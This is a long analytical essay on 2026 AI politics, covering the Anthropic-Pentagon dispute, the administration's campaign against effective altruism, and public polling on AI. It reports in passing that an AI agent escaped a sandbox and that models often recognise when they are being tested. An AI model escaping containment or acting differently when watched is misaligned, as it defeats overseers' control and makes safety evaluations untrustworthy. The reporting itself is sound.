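Some critics think the laboratories don't intend to slow down. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, written two days before Amodei's essay appeared, sets the warnings beside a week of product launches and revelations about military contracts. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and who should set the pace if not a chief executive with a lead to protect.

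These critics can cite the companies' own documents. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal, though this is the kind of self-improvement that worries Amodei. OpenAI answers that such a system would also work on keeping AI safe. Amodei writes that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage", and that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules.

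The companies have also done things that put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for publishing them anyway. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators.

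These costs are small compared with what the companies spend on development, but they show that the companies have done more than talk. Even a sincere proposal is weak if nobody can enforce it, so Constantin's three omissions matter more than anyone's motives. A company would give much better evidence of being serious by accepting a numerical limit, letting an outsider test its models against that limit, and holding back a profitable model that crossed it.

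### What "the industry believes" can mean

The claim that "the industry believes AI could kill everyone" may be about the industry's researchers or its chief executives. If it is about researchers, it needs a survey to support it, since Hubinger and Coxon are only two people. If it is about chief executives, it is false of some of them, judging by what they say in public. A claim about what companies want from governments depends on what they pay for, and by that test Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future want different laws.

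All AI companies share one belief, that somebody should keep building more powerful AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls this "imperative" and also proposes limits. Amodei thinks that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first, and Andreessen compares delay to murder. The companies' agreement deserves little weight as expert testimony, because people who think nobody should build such systems seldom found AI companies, and those who come to think so while working at one tend to leave, as Coxon did.

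## Why did the Trump administration campaign against effective altruism in 2026?

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Within about a week, President Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax, and a Pentagon account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Officials were responding to a warning about a technique by criticizing a movement. By then they had been quarrelling with Anthropic for more than a year, mostly over matters that had little to do with effective altruism.

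### From woke models to a woke company

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its examples was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. This was a complaint about a product, and anyone could check it by asking for a picture of George Washington. Neutrality is harder to check, because people disagree about what a neutral answer on abortion would be. Still, the requirement applied to a model's output, whatever its makers believed. That same month the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic.

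David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, had a different complaint, which was about Anthropic as a company. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, Anthropic had been lobbying Congress that spring against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* reports that Sacks also took the company's hiring of three former Biden officials as a sign that it would not support his agenda.

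In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of AI. Sacks replied on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This is the usual argument about regulatory capture, that strict rules burden start-ups most. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports this alongside similar remarks by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Both men suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes.

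Anthropic had just supported SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to report on safety. The law's heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million a year, which counts against Sacks's claim about start-ups. Sacks could answer that fifty different state laws would burden small companies even if each one were mild. That is a reasonable worry about legislation, but it has no bearing on whether Clark was right to be afraid.

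Amodei answered a week later. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reports that he complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions. He also pointed out that the company had praised some of Trump's orders on AI. 404 Media thought he was grovelling. Amodei had already told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's aims had nothing to do with being "woke" or opposing it.

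### Weapons and surveillance

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Early in 2026 the department and Anthropic disagreed over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to use it for every lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

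Neither condition depended on effective altruism, or on any belief about human extinction or future generations. Surveillance is a standard concern of AI ethics, and Amodei justified the other condition by saying that present systems are too unreliable to run weapons without people.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him calling Anthropic a "WOKE COMPANY". In 2025 "woke" had described what a model produced, but here it described a firm in a dispute over contract terms, not over anything Claude had written. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, brought the movement into the dispute the same day, accusing Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocking its "defective altruism".

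Apart from the insults, Hegseth made a serious argument that an elected government should decide, within the law, how its armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not have a veto. The usual answer is that a supplier may decline a sale, and a customer who dislikes its terms can go elsewhere. But the administration went further. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under that ban, a defense contractor that made aircraft parts could not have used Claude for its payroll.

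### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco handled the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) called that designation unprecedented. The federal appeals court in Washington handled a second designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. This second law is easier to apply to an American company because it concerns the risk of sabotage by "any person" rather than by "an adversary".

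Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the government's evidence "slim" and found that it had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company the hearing required by the Fifth. Law & Crime quotes her remark that invoking national security "is not a blank check" to retaliate against critics. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Her March order, Lin (2026), had left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means, and MeriTalk reports that the August ruling did too.

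The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation during the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in mid-November that the ruling still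 stood.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Hegseth's post lacked a premise like this, which explains why a fact about the company would matter to the product. A company that trains and updates a model could change or restrict it if the company came to object to a military operation. People can examine this premise, for instance by asking whether the Pentagon could run a fixed copy of Claude that Anthropic can't alter. But the premise applies to every AI supplier, including one run by accelerationists. Effective altruism is relevant at most to guessing which supplier is most likely to object.

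The administration also treated Claude as important and dangerous while attacking Anthropic. In April the White House chief of staff arranged to meet Amodei about the hacking abilities of a new model, Mythos (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). In June a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, led Anthropic to take down Mythos and its sister model Fable, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). This cut off allied governments that had come to rely on Mythos. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the administration insists no vendor should be able to cut off the United States in this way.

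### September

Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

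He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. So his resignation is poor evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. It is better evidence that models now often recognise when someone is testing them, which he saw for himself.

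Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development. Trump rejected the idea the next day, and on Monday 14 September he wrote six posts about it, calling himself "the Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change and to the investigations of his links with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

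Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but a warning that could bankrupt the companies giving it is better evidence than one they would profit from. His question also conflicts with Sacks's charge that Anthropic seeks regulation for profit, because rules that would ruin the company could not also protect it from rivals. Both can be true only if the companies publicly ask for strong rules but expect weak ones. That is possible, but Trump did not argue it.

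The administration attacked effective altruism in the same few days. The Pentagon's technology office published the post about Americanism, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy in memes.

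Trump's claim was about the technique, and Michael's was about an ideology. Connecting the two requires assuming that people fear AI only because effective altruists taught them to. That assumption is false, because Hinton, Bengio and most of the researchers Katja Grace surveyed did not learn to fear AI from effective altruists.

Conservative media supplied the details. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, Strom (2026) correctly noted that Bankman-Fried's money had launched Anthropic's growth. He then called the safety organisations a "clan" whose independence was invented, and argued that because Bankman-Fried once lobbied for rules on cryptocurrency, Amodei's requests for rules on AI were the same trick. Bankman-Fried did want regulation and did steal from his customers, but the theft doesn't show that the regulation was a bad idea.

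### The memo

In the week of 21 September a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that its writer was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. He wanted to show that the movement was a cultish fringe with Amodei at its foundation. Sorted by target, the claims they describe look like this:

| Claim in the memo | Target | Evidence for or against it |
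|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" | Ideology | Its donors paid to train many safety researchers, but the fear is older than the movement and common outside it |
| It prefers "foreigners over citizens" | Ideology | Its early donors gave mainly to global health, because a dollar does more good in poor countries |
| It prefers "shrimp over families" | Ideology | Some members do argue that shrimp matter, which is different from ranking them above families |
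| It prefers "future hypothetical people over the living" | Ideology | This fits some longtermists, but not the members who pay for malaria nets |
| It prefers "possible machine minds over Americans" | Ideology | Some members want more work on the welfare of AI systems |
| Amodei helped to build the movement's network | Industry and ideology | Ord and MacAskill founded the movement. Amodei had early contacts with people close to it and says he is not a member |
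| His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband belong to "the Anthropic knot" | Industry and ideology | Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the main funders and now works at Anthropic |
| The movement is linked with abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" | Ideology | The writer does not directly tie these to Amodei |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Ideology and industry | He was the movement's best-known donor and a large investor in Anthropic. The writer mentions him without linking him to the other issues |

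The word "knot" fairly describes the family ties and the money. The disputes about shrimp and abortion could at most make a reader trust the movement's judgement less, which matters only to someone who was relying on that judgement. None of the nine claims is about a technique or a product, so a reader could accept all of them and still not know whether engineers can keep control of a system more capable than they are, or whether Claude is safe to use in a hospital.

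Anthropic's people responded to the charge that they belonged to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei had already told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that Claude follows, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials are accurate about the label, but less accurate about the company's early staff and funding. They are also an odd defence, because they don't challenge the premise that a warning is worth less if it comes from an effective altruist. Anthropic could have said that the truth of its warnings doesn't depend on who gives them.

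### The administration's reasons

Officials said that slowing down would hand the lead in AI to China, and Sacks argued that stricter rules would make American companies less competitive. This argument is respectable and doesn't depend on the danger being a hoax. Amodei accepts much of it, but he and Trump differ about whether other countries would agree to limits. Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "just announced" that he would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had said this. The day before, China's minister of state security had written that AI endangered his country's security, and had named Anthropic's Mythos as a threat. This shows that Beijing is worried about American AI, but not that it would agree to limits on Chinese AI.

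The second reason was distrust of people nobody elected. Fox News traced the push for regulation to a donor network in Mizell (2026), *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. It reported that Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was considering a $1 billion programme on AI. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* goes further, arguing that effective altruists think their moral calculations entitle them to override constitutional processes.

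The same distrust could apply to Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for campaigns against state AI laws. But the Dossier's complaint does not fit the Pentagon dispute well, because a company that refuses to sell on certain terms is not overriding anything, and Congress could still pass a law about autonomous weapons.

The third reason, military authority, is the strongest of the three, but it concerns one contract. A general who thinks suppliers should not restrict how he uses a model has no reason to care whether they donate to malaria charities.

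Reporters found other motives. According to Forlini, the administration wanted to prevent regulation, partly because it feared that a slowdown would sink the stock market, and it attacked effective altruism to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to legislation. Curi and Caputo's sources described Amodei as an easy foil. One senior official said that White House staff had advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird".

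By September both parties had members who worried about AI, and a campaign against a little-known, left-leaning movement could make that worry look partisan. This motive explains the officials' choice of effective altruism better than any of the three stated reasons does. But the motive doesn't refute the argument about China.

### Ten thousand posts

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was spreading the attack. In Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, he describes how he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the message, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. He names these four:

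- effective altruism is a "doomer cult"
- AI safety belongs to the "woke left"
- METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, deserves distrust
- existing liability law can take the place of new regulation

The first two are about ideology, and the third is about an organisation that Amodei's plan might rely on. Only the fourth is about what a government should do. It may be right, and a lawyer could assess it without knowing who posted it.

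The lines of attack were all old, but Johnston found that each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation and after Amodei's essay. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, to Andreessen Horowitz, to political groups with industry ties such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, or to the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He concluded that the critics were running the sort of funded messaging campaign they accused their opponents of running.

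His method can show who posted and when, but it gives weaker evidence of coordination, because people reacting separately to the same news could also cause a spike in posts. He searched for accounts that were attacking AI safety, so his figures can't show what share of all the criticism came from people with ties to the industry. He found several critics with no known ties, including Mike Adams, who posts as the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, who is on the left and thinks the fear of AI is industry hype. The sorting also depends on the AI tools and his choice of categories, which another researcher might have defined differently.

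Johnston (2026) had better evidence of coordination in an earlier case. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* pointed to suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Similar wording is hard to explain by shared news alone. For the September campaign, the equivalent evidence would be shared drafts or records of payment.

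Johnston is not neutral. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk. His judgments about what counts as an attack or a tie to industry may reflect this. He concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting fear of AI and deserve scepticism.

### Did it work?

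The campaign did not stop the public from worrying. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This doesn't show that the campaign backfired, because Coxon's posts, the companies' warnings and the hacking incidents were also turning people against AI. Hostility might have grown faster if officials had said nothing.

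The November elections give a little more evidence. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from opponents of regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favour AI safety or take a populist line against the industry. Sacks was right that his opponents were well funded. Two of the populist groups set out to defeat eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. That record doesn't prove the groups' influence, because a committee can choose to attack candidates who are already losing, and the Democrats did well that year for many reasons. Voters also rejected the industry's side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, though a person can vote against a data centre without any opinion about superintelligence.

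The effect on legislation is harder to see. Vice President Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed Trump in September, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Hallas (2026) thought in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump was setting himself up for a war with Congress as well as with industry leaders. But Congress already looked deadlocked on the day Trump wrote his posts, so its later inaction is weak evidence that the campaign worked. In November, Amodei was still outlining the legislation he wanted.

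The campaign could have had a narrower effect by making Republicans worried about AI reluctant to say so. Researchers could test this with an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, showing the Pentagon's slogan to half of a sample of Republican voters and then asking all of them how dangerous they think AI is and whether they would support a safety law.

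## What is the public judging when it judges AI?

Most Americans already took the danger from AI seriously when officials began to attack effective altruism. On 13–15 September 2026, while Trump was calling fear of AI a hoax, Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, which add up to the 63% in the headlines. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

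"Moderate" is a loose word. One person may mean a 5% chance by it and another 40%, and without the moderate answers the total falls to 37%. The magazine The Argument used the stricter word "likely" when it surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The attack on Hugging Face came between the two polls and may have frightened people, but we can't tell by how much, because the wording and the kind of sample also changed. Many Americans were already worried before 2026. In May 2023, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

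In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters both expected extinction and left AI off that list. Perhaps those in that quarter think extinction is far off, or that no government can prevent it. They may also have used the question to express a general dislike of AI. In that case, their answers would be opinions about something else, such as chatbots or billionaires, rather than forecasts about a technique. One question about extinction isn't enough to distinguish these groups.

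### What the questions are about

Surveys with several questions are more useful here because the same people give their views on different targets. The table draws on three. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers 1,320 American adults interviewed between 16 June and 19 July. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

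| Subject of the question | Survey | Answers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | Annenberg | 39% negative, 18% positive | None in particular |
| AI's impact on medical research and discoveries | Annenberg, from its February–March wave of 1,330 adults | 57% positive, 16% negative | Products, for one use |
| "the construction of new data centers in your area" | Annenberg | 61% oppose, 14% support | Industry |
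| Whether AI will do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives | Quinnipiac | 53% harm, 34% good | Products |
| Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Technique |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac | 74% little or none, 24% some or a lot | Industry |
| The pace of AI's development | AP-NORC | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Technique, or the companies that set the pace |

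None of these questions is about an ideology, so they don't show what Americans think of effective altruists.

People's answers change a good deal depending on which use of AI they are asked about. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life over its two waves, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected good from AI than harm. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 45% of respondents agreed that using AI "in science and technology" would make life better for the average person, while 35% agreed that it would make it worse. Even so, 70% expected unintended harm. Many people who dislike AI in general therefore make an exception for laboratories and hospitals, which suggests that they are not judging by the word "AI" alone.

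People who use AI a lot distinguish more between its effects. In Annenberg's full tables, 44% of heavy users expect AI to be good for education and 31% expect it to be bad. Among people who never use it, 14% expect it to be good and 49% expect it to be bad. But heavy users are as pessimistic as everyone else about privacy and data security, where 69% of them expect harm.

Some common poll questions leave unclear what "AI" refers to. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters about AI between 27 February and 3 March, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that 26% had a favourable view and 46% a negative one. In April, Fox News reported 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable. Much of the difference between the polls comes from people who took neither side, who made up 28% of NBC's voters and only 3% of Fox's. A person asked whether she likes AI has to decide whether that means ChatGPT, killer drones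 or Sam Altman. Annenberg's question about whether the government has done enough to regulate AI, to which 68% answered "too little", is unclear in the same way.

### Trust in AI and trust in its makers

Americans give AI and the people who make it similarly low ratings for trust, but the two ratings mean different things. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 76% of 1,397 adults thought they could trust AI "hardly ever" or "only some of the time", according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and checks its answers might sensibly say she can trust it only some of the time, without being hostile to it. Saying that she has no trust at all in a company's leaders is a much harsher judgement.

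Quinnipiac's September poll allows a fairer comparison, since the same people answered both questions. If 74% distrust the leaders and only 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life, then at least 21% of Americans distrust the leaders without expecting AI to harm them on balance. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives similar figures from Bentley University and Gallup. Nearly four in ten adults think AI does more harm than good, but only 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly. At least a third of adults must therefore withhold trust from businesses without condemning AI. (That question is about any business that uses AI, so it includes banks and shops as well as OpenAI.)

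These figures are a minimum for how many people separate the technology from the companies. That group is sizeable, but the others don't necessarily confuse the two. A person who distrusts AI companies and also expects harm from AI may have a separate reason for each view.

Many Americans also seem to think that AI leaders are sincere but not trustworthy. About half of those in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, The Express Tribune reports. A fortnight later, only 24% told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in such leaders. The samples were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people hold both views, which is reasonable because a sincere person may be reckless. The *Politico* result also counts against the idea that most of the public thinks the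 warnings are a sales pitch.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people, and that most want development slowed but not stopped. So someone who agrees that AI threatens humanity may be picturing a criminal or a government using it, not AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac's and *Politico*'s main questions on human survival count both fears together.

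### Data centres

Data centres are the visible part of the AI industry, and opposition to them grew quickly in 2026. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Among Republicans it rose from 39% to 54%, although a Republican president was urging the country to build them. Over the same months, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

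Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people both times, so the rise can't come from a different mix of respondents. Their opinions of AI and of data centres didn't move together. One changed a lot while the other stayed the same, which suggests that people weren't simply judging one thing called AI.

Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Opposition to a nearby data centre differed much less, at 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users. At least 31% of heavy users therefore opposed a nearby data centre without expecting AI to harm the country. This is the best available evidence that the public separates two of the four targets.

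Money seems to be one reason people oppose data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier *Politico* poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to people's energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. The Rainey Center, a think tank, found that telling voters that modern data centres recycle their water shifted opinion by a net 31 points in favour. Someone who objected to data centres because she disliked chatbots would have little reason to change her mind over energy bills or water use.

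In its March poll, Quinnipiac gave people who opposed a data centre three reasons to choose from, and 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). The list did not include dislike of AI or of the company, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents had those reasons.

The wording of the question may matter too. Quinnipiac asked about an "AI data center" and found 65% opposed, while Annenberg, at about the same time, asked about "new data centers" and found 49% opposed. Much of that 16-point gap may come from the 30% of Annenberg's respondents who said they neither supported nor opposed the centres, rather than from the mention of AI. A pollster could test this by including "AI" in the question for a random half of a sample and leaving it out for the rest.

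### Does the word change the judgement?

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), published the year before ChatGPT appeared, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues reported two studies in which people read about the same computer system under different names. Most participants lived in the United Kingdom.

In Langer and colleagues' first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated what it referred to. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system", harder for people to control than a "computer program", and more capable than a "sophisticated statistical model". They also gave it more human characteristics than most of the other terms. But the term made no significant difference when people were asked whether the system could do each of thirteen jobs, such as diagnosing an illness or predicting the weather,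 better than a person.

In the second study, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, a decision-maker chose which machine part he should check in a factory. In the other, it judged his performance in a call centre from recordings of his calls. Different people read different descriptions of the decision-maker: "an algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "a computer program", "an automated system", "a robot", "a sophisticated statistical model" or a human manager.

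People trusted the "algorithm", the "statistical model" and the "robot" more than the "artificial intelligence", and rated the first two as fairer. "Computer program" did no better than "artificial intelligence" on either measure. The terms made no difference on a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings in the call centre and the worst in the factory.

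Langer and colleagues partly repeated an earlier study in which Lee found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign factory work. They got the same result with the terms "computer program" and "robot", but with "artificial intelligence" people trusted the manager more. They concluded that a researcher's choice of word can decide whether a finding holds up. That is true, but people also trusted the manager more when the term was "algorithm", the word Lee had used. Wording can't explain that difference from Lee's result, so it must come from chance or from the people who took part.

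The participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name, so they had to judge it mostly by that. A nurse who has used a scan-reading program for a year has much better information than its name. There seems to be no direct replication since ChatGPT's release, and the effect could now be larger or smaller because "artificial intelligence" is a more familiar term and people associate it with particular products.

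In later work on a related question, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that people think content less accurate when it carries an AI label, though the labels have limited effects beyond that. Unlike the labels in Langer's study, these give readers real information about how the content was made.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports experiments in which people thought worse of AIs in general after one AI did something wrong. It also describes earlier work on "algorithmic transference", in which an AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a person's failure lowered their opinion of other people. This may be because people see AIs as a uniform group.

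People are sometimes right to judge one AI system by another, since two chatbots may run on the same model. An experiment could distinguish sensible caution from conflation by varying how much the two systems have in common.

### Two cases, and how little they prove

Outside the laboratory, good examples of dislike spreading from one thing called AI to another are hard to find. Luccioni and LaCroix give two possible ones. People angry about data centres vandalised Mila, a research institute, and American students booed graduation speakers for any mention of AI. The students would presumably have booed praise for a program that finds tumours as much as praise for ChatGPT.

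Neither case is conclusive. The vandals may have known what Mila was and blamed its researchers for making data centres necessary. Luccioni photographed a Montréal window with "FUCK AI" written beside "SOCIAL WAR ON THE SMART CITY", which looks more like a political agenda than confusion about AI. The students may have been booing because of the job market. To show that the name was responsible, one would need to find people who accepted a tool until they learned it was "AI", then dropped it for a reason that applied only to chatbots or generated pictures.

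There is little evidence that conflation misleads the public. Laboratory studies show that labels can shift judgements and that blame can spread from one AI system to others, but polls mostly show people giving different answers about different things. Polls may miss some conflation, though, because their questions separate the companies from the technology, which people rarely do in everyday conversation.

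Public judgements of AI depend partly on what people picture when they hear the word. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected over 12,000 responses from a nationally representative American sample during one year and sorted the metaphors people used for AI into 20 main kinds. People generally saw AI as warm and competent, and over the year they came to see it as warmer and more human-like. People are unlikely to describe a data centre or a face-matching camera as warm, so many respondents were probably thinking of chatbots. The metaphors and impressions together explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI.

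### Judging the whole package

The public has good reason to judge techniques, products and companies together, because most people never encounter a technique on its own. They encounter a chatbot that a particular company sells, trained on other people's writing and running in a data center that may raise their electricity bills. Since they can't have the chatbot without the rest, it is reasonable for them to weigh the company's conduct and their bills against the chatbot's usefulness when deciding whether to welcome it.

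She also has to guess what the companies will do next, which depends partly on their motives. In a CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies encouraged people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers. Smaller but sizeable numbers, perhaps majorities, also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine. People who suspect the companies of seeking power or replacing workers, and who cannot test a model themselves, have some reason to be wary of the companies' assurances.

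Part of this distrust has little to do with AI. Climate Power (2026), an American advocacy group, cites a survey of 6,260 people in which 64% agreed that "things in America are rigged for the elite", and only 27% had a lot of trust or some trust in technology companies to develop AI. People who think the country is rigged will expect any profitable new technology to be rigged too. They may be right about who will profit, but they are judging the country's economy rather than AI.

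The defence covers only the package a person is offered. A small program that helps a radiologist read scans on the hospital's own computers does not bring a data centre to the patient's town, and its maker may have no connection with OpenAI. A patient who refuses it because she is angry about chatbots has judged the wrong package. The polls on medical research suggest that few people would do this, but their questions were about medicine in general, not about a choice that a patient had to make.

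## Should a law aim at the model, its use or the company?

A law must specify who has to obey it and when. The test for this is the law's *trigger*, which can be a fact about a model, about how people use the model, or about the company that made it. Each choice depends on a premise linking the trigger to the risk. A rule for large models, for example, makes sense only if larger models tend to be more dangerous.

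Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and publishes it for anyone to download. A small software firm trains the model a little further on a client's past hiring decisions and sells the result as a tool that ranks job applicants. Because the client used to hire mostly men, the tool ranks women lower. A criminal downloads the same model and uses it to help break into a hospital's computers.

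### Rules on models

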